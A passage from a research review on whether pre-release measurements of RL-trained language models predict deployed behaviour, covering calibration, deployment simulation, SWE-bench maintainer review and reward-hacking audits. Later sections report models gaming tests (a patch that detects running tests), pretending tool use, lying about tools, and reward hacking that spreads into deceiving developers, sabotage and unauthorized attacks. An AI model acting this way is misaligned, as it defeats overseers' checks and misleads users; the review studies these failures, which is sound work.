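Accuracy can rise because a model stops declining to answer. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 factual questions and gets 250 right. After training, it answers 950 and gets 300 right. Accuracy over all questions rises from 25 to 30 percent, but wrong answers increase from 250 to 650.

To separate these effects, Tu and colleagues report how many questions each model left unanswered, and its accuracy on the questions that all the models being compared attempted. They also measure *calibration*, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The method sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and computes the expected calibration error:

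ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) · |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

A model that is 90 percent confident in all its answers and right half the time has an ECE of 0.4.

| Model | Training | Unanswered | Shared accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction tuning | 2,492 | 17.4 | 0.591 |
| | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 76 | 17.5 | 0.640 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1 | 0.600 |
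| DeepSeek | V3, instruction tuning | 480 | 27.5 | 0.496 |
| | R1, reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6 | 0.317 |

The 32-billion-parameter reasoning models almost never declined to answer, and they were no more accurate on the shared questions. But unanswered questions fell nearly as much in the supervised model as in the one trained with reinforcement learning, so this isn't good evidence that RLVR caused the drop. Learning to write long reasoning may be enough to cause it. In the DeepSeek pair, calibration on the shared questions improved. Overconfidence doesn't follow automatically from RLVR, so it is worth measuring in each model.

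The paper proposes a minimum standard for reporting RLVR results:

- Researchers test the base and trained models with the same budget, plot accuracy against the number of attempts, and use at least three seeds with error bars.
- They report unanswered questions, shared accuracy and calibration alongside accuracy. If a language model does the grading, they also show how much the scores change when its prompt changes.
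- They check each benchmark for contamination and include at least one that appears clean.

This would catch most of the problems in the retests. However, it doesn't specify whether the three seeds are for training or only for sampling answers, and it has no rule for choosing checkpoints. Three sampling runs are also too few for a 30-problem test.

### Reading one training run

The following training run is invented. The tests use 500 held-out problems with 64 samples each and 300 out-of-distribution problems with 16 samples each. At each of the four checkpoints, a person who makes no mistakes also audits 300 randomly chosen accepted answers to held-out problems. The numbers of wrong answers found are 6, 6, 9 and 45, in checkpoint order. Audited correctness is the held-out pass rate multiplied by the share of audited answers that were right. Results are percentages with standard errors.

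| Checkpoint | Training reward | Held-out pass rate | Audited correctness | Pass@64 | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.0 ± 0.5 | 49.0 ± 1.6 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 94.0 ± 1.1 | 41.0 ± 2.1 |
| Step 200 | 68.0 ± 0.4 | 66.0 ± 1.5 | 64.7 ± 1.6 | 93.0 ± 1.1 | 43.0 ± 2.1 |
| Step 600 | 80.0 ± 0.4 | 73.0 ± 1.5 | 70.8 ± 1.6 | 89.0 ± 1.4 | 44.5 ± 2.1 |
| Step 1,200 | 91.0 ± 0.3 | 76.0 ± 1.6 | 64.6 ± 2.1 | 84.0 ± 1.6 | 43.0 ± 2.1 |

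The checkpoints answered the same problems, so the changes between them have smaller errors than the table suggests. A paired analysis gives these changes, in points:

| Change | Held-out pass rate | Audited correctness | Pass@64 | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to step 200 | +17.0 ± 1.2 | +16.7 ± 1.4 | −1.0 ± 1.0 | +2.0 ± 1.5 |
| Step 200 to 600 | +7.0 ± 1.0 | +6.1 ± 1.3 | −4.0 ± 1.3 | +1.5 ± 1.5 |
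| Step 600 to 1,200 | +3.0 ± 1.0 | −6.2 ± 2.0 | −5.0 ± 1.4 | −1.5 ± 1.5 |

Twelve comparisons, like repeated audits, need a stricter threshold than the usual 1.96 standard errors. A threshold of about three standard errors keeps the chance of even one false alarm among the twelve to around 3 percent. By this rule, the first drop in pass@64 and all three out-of-distribution changes could be noise.

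Up to step 200, the effects of training were almost entirely beneficial. Between steps 200 and 600, correctness kept improving while pass@64 fell by 4 points, which indicates that the model's solutions became less varied but that it did not exploit the verifier much. The rise from 6 to 9 wrong answers in the audit could easily be due to chance.

After step 600, training reward rose by 11 points but the held-out pass rate rose by only 3, so most of the extra reward was specific to the training problems. Even the 3-point gain was misleading, because the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 3 to 15 percent and correctness fell. The model had learned an exploit that also worked on new problems. Coverage also narrowed further.

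The out-of-distribution scores show no clear decline, but they don't rule one out. The 95 percent interval for the last change runs from −4.4 to +1.4 points, so checking for a 3-point loss would require a larger test.

Step 600 is the best checkpoint for a user who gets one answer per question, because its audited correctness is 6 points higher than that of either neighboring checkpoint. Choosing by training reward or held-out pass rate would have selected step 1,200. Step 200 is better for someone who can draw 64 samples and reliably recognize a correct one. Its coverage is 4 points higher than step 600's and about the same as the base model's, and it needs far fewer attempts than the base model on most problems. If the user relies on the training verifier to recognize correct answers, about 2 percent of the answers it accepts at step 200 will be wrong.

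The chosen checkpoint should still be tested on fresh problems before anyone quotes its 70.8 percent, although selection bias should be small with a lead this large. More training seeds aren't needed to choose between existing models, but they would be needed to recommend 600 steps to someone else, because in another run the exploit might appear at step 300 or not at all.

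## Which measurements predict failures after deployment?

The developer in the invented example chose step 600 from measurements taken before anyone used the model. To find out whether such measurements predict failures in use, someone has to make a forecast from them before release, record what the model then does with real users, and check whether the forecast was closer than a simple guess. Suppose a developer forecasts 50 harassing replies per 100,000 and the actual rate is 60. If the previous model's rate was 58, assuming no change would have been closer.

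Most of the evidence so far does not include outcomes after deployment. Rahman and colleagues compared the saturation step and the faithfulness of the reasoning with benchmark scores, and Zhang compared the static audit of test suites with rewards during training. OpenAI has come closest to a complete test, in a study of misbehavior in chat.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave. They call their method *deployment simulation*. For the release of GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2, it worked as follows:

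1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet, and add any to the list.
4. Have another model, with fixed grading instructions, check every reply for each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
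5. After release, grade a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

They tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with self-harm. The other nine included inventing tool results and claiming to have finished work that wasn't finished. They analyzed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations with four GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026. The sample left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe ordinary chat. They made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcome, and reconstructed the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts afterward.

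### Did the forecasts beat simple guesses?

It is easiest to forecast whether a kind of misbehavior will become more or less common. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of about 84 percent of the changes by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues compared it with an existing OpenAI test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. The actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92 percent), compared with 7 (54 percent) for the difficult prompts.

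Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions concern extremism. Neither the old nor the new model had given an unsafe reply to those prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of the remaining 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. Much of the simulation's lead therefore comes from one rare category. The ties still show a real weakness in the difficult prompts, because a test that every model passes can't predict a rise in unsafe replies.

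The forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. But some kinds of misbehavior are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that ranks the common ones above the rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the published rates was 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median errors were about the same, a factor of 1.47 for the simulation and 1.53 for the old rates.

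The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts the model has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
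| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had registered a formal test in advance. It scores a forecast p against an actual rate r by

loss = −[r · log p + (1 − r) · log(1 − p)]

and averages over the categories. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories but a slightly higher average, so it didn't beat the guess that nothing would change (p = 0.66). The average depends heavily on a few common categories. Without the false statements in the table's first row, the simulation would have come out ahead. Without lying about tools, it would have fallen much further behind.

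The simulation was more accurate than reusing the old rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in three of the other nine. This split is less encouraging than it looks, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and selecting the ones that did guarantees that a forecast of no change will look bad. The simulation is still useful in a way the average doesn't capture, because it can warn that a rate will change and reusing the old rates cannot. For example, it correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple.

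The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered the final, scored forecasts on April 20, after the release but the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The final forecasts beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the results, and they say the comparison shouldn't count as confirmation.

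The improvements didn't help in every category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published with the model, implies a harassment rate of 46.6 per 100,000. The revised forecast was 36.5, which was further from the actual rate of 63.4. OpenAI used the release forecasts mainly to check for large regressions, which is about as much as the results support.

### A forecast that was 21 times too low

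In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this a form of reward hacking. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later automated audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release found it. This suggests that a simulation can reveal a new kind of misbehavior before users encounter it, but the evidence is limited to one fairly common behavior that the audit found in hindsight.

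The simulation-based forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a steep drop from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate about tripled. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been more accurate, since it was too low by a factor of only about three.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulation. Because the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. They then compared these replies with GPT-5.4's simulated replies to GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of users asking different things. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main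 problem was that the simulation generated replies through different software from the system that served users.

Simulating tools more realistically may fix this. In a later experiment with coding agents, a language model simulated the tools using the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a judging model was asked which of two continuations was real, it picked the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, up from 11.6 percent without these aids. For GPT-5.4, rates of misbehavior in the simulation were also close to the real ones. It is unknown whether more realistic tools would have corrected the calculator forecast.

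Rare failures are harder to predict. OpenAI says the method can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The search for new kinds of misbehavior was less sensitive. Assuming the audit never misses anything that appears at least ten times, the search could rule out only new kinds with a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000, which would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations.

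The same grader also produced the forecast and the outcome, so any kind of deception it can't detect is missing from both numbers, and the forecast looks accurate. Several categories depend on reading the model's written reasoning and would become harder to measure if that reasoning stopped showing what the model was doing.

The study measures rates of misbehavior, not D (true correctness in use), because none of its 20 categories covers whether an answer to a mathematics problem is right. Researchers could replay users' technical questions in the same way, but someone would have to judge the answers to questions with no stored solution.

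### Tests that look like tests

Williams and colleagues also found a reason benchmarks might be poor predictors. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as evaluations, but at least 98.9 percent of the records from each conventional test, including AIME problems and coding benchmarks. A model that can recognize a test may not behave differently on it. But in the alignment tests, the model's reasoning referred to oversight in 62 to 76 percent of records, compared with 0.12 percent in real use, so a good score on those tests is weak evidence about its behavior with users.

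Outside researchers don't have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 63.9 percent of comparisons, the simulation correctly identified which of two models would do better. This is accurate enough for outsiders to do a rough check.

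### Would a maintainer accept the code?

In programming, one check is whether people would use code that passes the tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and a model succeeds on an issue if its proposed change, or patch, passes hidden tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. Maintainers decide which changes their projects accept, and these four didn't know who had written each patch.

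The projects' maintainers would have accepted only about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their strictness. To measure that strictness, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34 percent into an adjusted score of 50. The adjusted scores averaged 24.2 points below the models' benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

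The adjustment is uncertain because the 68 percent comes from 47 patches and has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's intervals don't include. If the maintainers' true acceptance rate for good human patches were 55 percent, the model with 34 percent would score 62 percent after adjustment. If the true rate were 81 percent, it would score 42 percent. The finding that passing tests overstates usefulness holds in both cases.

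It is less clear how much of the gap comes from incorrect patches that passed the tests. Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, but they rejected others, which may have been correct, because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, gives a much lower figure for incomplete repairs alone. Experts judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete, though they seem to have reviewed only the patches on which two model judges disagreed strongly, so the true number could be higher.

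METR's maintainers were also making hypothetical decisions about old issues, and the models had no chance to respond to comments. Records of real decisions avoid these problems. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) found that projects accepted 54.4 percent of agents' proposals for making software faster and 73.3 percent of humans' proposals. These are outcomes from real use, but nobody had predicted them from a measurement of the agents, and the agents and humans may have worked on different tasks.

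Even a benchmark that perfectly predicted which of these proposals maintainers would accept could fail to predict whether the code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 such proposals from six agents and reran 30 of the accepted ones. Eighteen delivered the promised speedup, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant speedup or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behavior on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Maintainers were much more likely to accept a proposal if the agent had a good record in the same project, while the presence of tests made no detectable difference.

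Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark built around a maintainer's decision whether to accept a patch. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it has 150 tasks and grades patches with hidden tests and a checklist that a maintainer wrote. This grading should be closer to real standards than tests alone, though a model can learn to satisfy a checklist without giving better answers, as in the rubric experiments.

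### Test suites that err in both directions

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan measured how often a model could write a patch that passed a task's tests without fixing the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 22.4 percent. One of its patches skipped the faulty code only when it detected that particular tests were running.

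Zhang and others quote an older figure from this audit, 25 to 28.5 percent for two sets of tasks. Rajan has since compared every successful patch with the real fix and found that on three of the 14 flagged tasks, the attacker had written the real fix rather than an exploit. The corrected figure still depends on the attacker: Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 57.8 percent of the same tasks. The figure also depends on what counts as wrong, because a patch can differ from the reference on inputs that the issue never mentions. Only 8.2 percent of tasks had a Sonnet 4 patch that differed from the reference on an input the issue describes. For Sonnet 5.5, the share was 21.8 percent.

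These results come from deliberate attacks, so they show what training could reward, not how often it does. To estimate how often, Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and that another project had used to fine-tune a coding model. A reviewing model judged 6.9 percent of them to be wrong fixes, and 5.4 percent in a second collection, but no person checked these labels. Zhang's experiment with much smaller models found a similar rate, with about 7 percent of rewarded programs being true hacks.

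The audit also appears to predict benchmark scores. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had exploited than on other tasks of the same difficulty. But an attacker can only exploit a task if it can pass the tests, and such tasks are probably easier for other models too. Among groups of tasks also matched on whether the attacker could pass the tests, a gap that large was not especially unusual (p = 0.09). The evidence was stronger when Rajan pooled three runs of the attacker (p = 0.014). Even the pooled result only links the audit to inflated benchmark scores, and nobody has compared the audit with the same models' failures after deployment.

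Tests can also reject good work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set for coding agents. Language models wrote alternative patches that followed the task description, and in 1,091 tasks, or 48 percent, the tests rejected such a patch. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that this happens because developers write these tests to check one specific change, not every valid solution. METR found a wrongful rejection on only one of 27 issues from SWE-bench Verified, but people had already screened that benchmark for such tests. On an unscreened set, a low pass rate may mean that the model failed to guess what the tests required, and the model could do better with users than its score suggests.

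### When cheating spreads to other behavior

Learning an exploit in training can also lead to other kinds of misconduct later. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks used by Anthropic that allow cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive its developers about its aims, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, none of which the tasks had rewarded. Ordinary safety training in a chat format made it behave well on chat-like tests, but the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent.

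In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with a much larger model and 80 exploitable training tasks. In simulations, the trained model attacked computer systems without authorization to get a better score, which the model never did before this training. The trained model behaved well when there was no grader, and ordinary alignment tests showed little sign of the problem.

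This is good evidence that exploiting a verifier can cause misconduct elsewhere, and that a clean result on a standard test doesn't rule it out. It isn't yet enough to predict failures after deployment, because both teams chose or arranged conditions that favored cheating and observed the results in tests. Nobody has shown, for instance, that a model with a hacked share of 5 percent in training misbehaves more often with users than one with a share of 1 percent. Testing such a link would require counting the uses in which nothing went wrong as well as the cases of reward hacking.

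### Hard tasks and failing runs

Some developers want to predict failure while an agent is still working, so that they can stop it or call for help. Published predictors often have an AUC between 0.85 and 0.94, which means they rank a failed run as riskier than a successful one about nine times in ten. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can reach an AUC in this range without looking at the run.

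Their example uses two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved the easy task nine times and the hard task once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task a risk of 0.9. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor correctly gives the failure a higher risk. In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task, and the tie counts as half. The predictor ranks the last pair wrongly. The AUC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the predictor can't distinguish any two attempts at the same task.

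Across about 154,000 recorded runs in three collections, more than 99.93 percent of the pairs of runs compared different tasks or different models. Predicting failure only from how often each model failed each task gave an AUC of up to 0.945. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same model on the same task, predictors that had seen the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55, barely better than chance. They did better with weaker agents and later in the run, when stopping it would save less.

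With a fixed token budget, choosing in advance which tasks got more attempts worked better than only stopping runs that looked likely to fail. Stopping early became worthwhile only when the same-task AUC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

Detectors of reward hacking could have the same weakness. If only some training problems are easy to exploit, a detector can get a high score by recognizing those problems. That may be enough for a developer who plans to repair or remove them, as in a static audit. But a developer who wants to withhold the reward from individual rollouts would need to know how well the detector separates honest from dishonest answers to the same problem.

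### What each measurement has predicted

The table covers the main measurements. Nearly all are marked "None found", which means we found no published comparison between the measurement and a model's behavior in use. Nobody appears to have shown that any measure of overfitting in RLVR, taken before release, predicts how often a deployed model reasons incorrectly.

| Measurement | What it has predicted | Strength of the evidence | Main miss or false alarm | Test in use |
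|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Little by itself | Strong evidence against relying on it | Rises even when the labels are wrong | None found |
| Held-out pass rate | Passes on new problems of the same kind | Strong if the problems are really new | Contamination, and exploits that carry over | None found |
| Saturation step and faithfulness | Held-out gains | Weak: a handful of models | Some models saturate early and still gain | None found |
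| Pass@k | Success with many attempts and a reliable check | Strong for that purpose | Lucky guesses count as ability | None found |
| Similarity of responses | Whether a problem was in the RLVR data | Moderate: average AUC of 0.70 | Ranks three pairs in ten wrongly | None found |
| Static audit of tests | Where training rewards wrong programs | Good, but only in small models | Exploits that first appear during training | None found |
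| Renaming objects | Shortcuts that depend on names | Good for one type of task | Every other shortcut | None found |
| Early answers and gradient fingerprints | Which responses use known exploits | Moderate, and uneven across tasks | Easy questions also allow early answers | None found |
| Random audits | The hacked share for the same model and tasks | Strong if the auditor is accurate | Errors the auditor can't recognize | None found |
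| Tests on other kinds of task | Performance on those tasks | Often weak, because the tests are small | Behavior that no test covers, such as refusals | None found |
| Passing a coding benchmark | Whether maintainers would accept a patch | Moderate: four maintainers, three projects | About half of passing patches aren't acceptable | Partial: hypothetical decisions |
| Cheating during training | Misconduct in simulations | Strong that it can happen, no evidence on how often | Ordinary alignment tests look clean | None found |
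| Early monitoring of a run | Which tasks are hard | Strong for tasks, near chance for single runs | High overall AUC hides the weakness | None found |
| Deployment simulation | Whether chat misbehavior rises or falls | Moderate: three releases by one company | Calculator hacking, 21 times too low | Yes, but not for reasoning |
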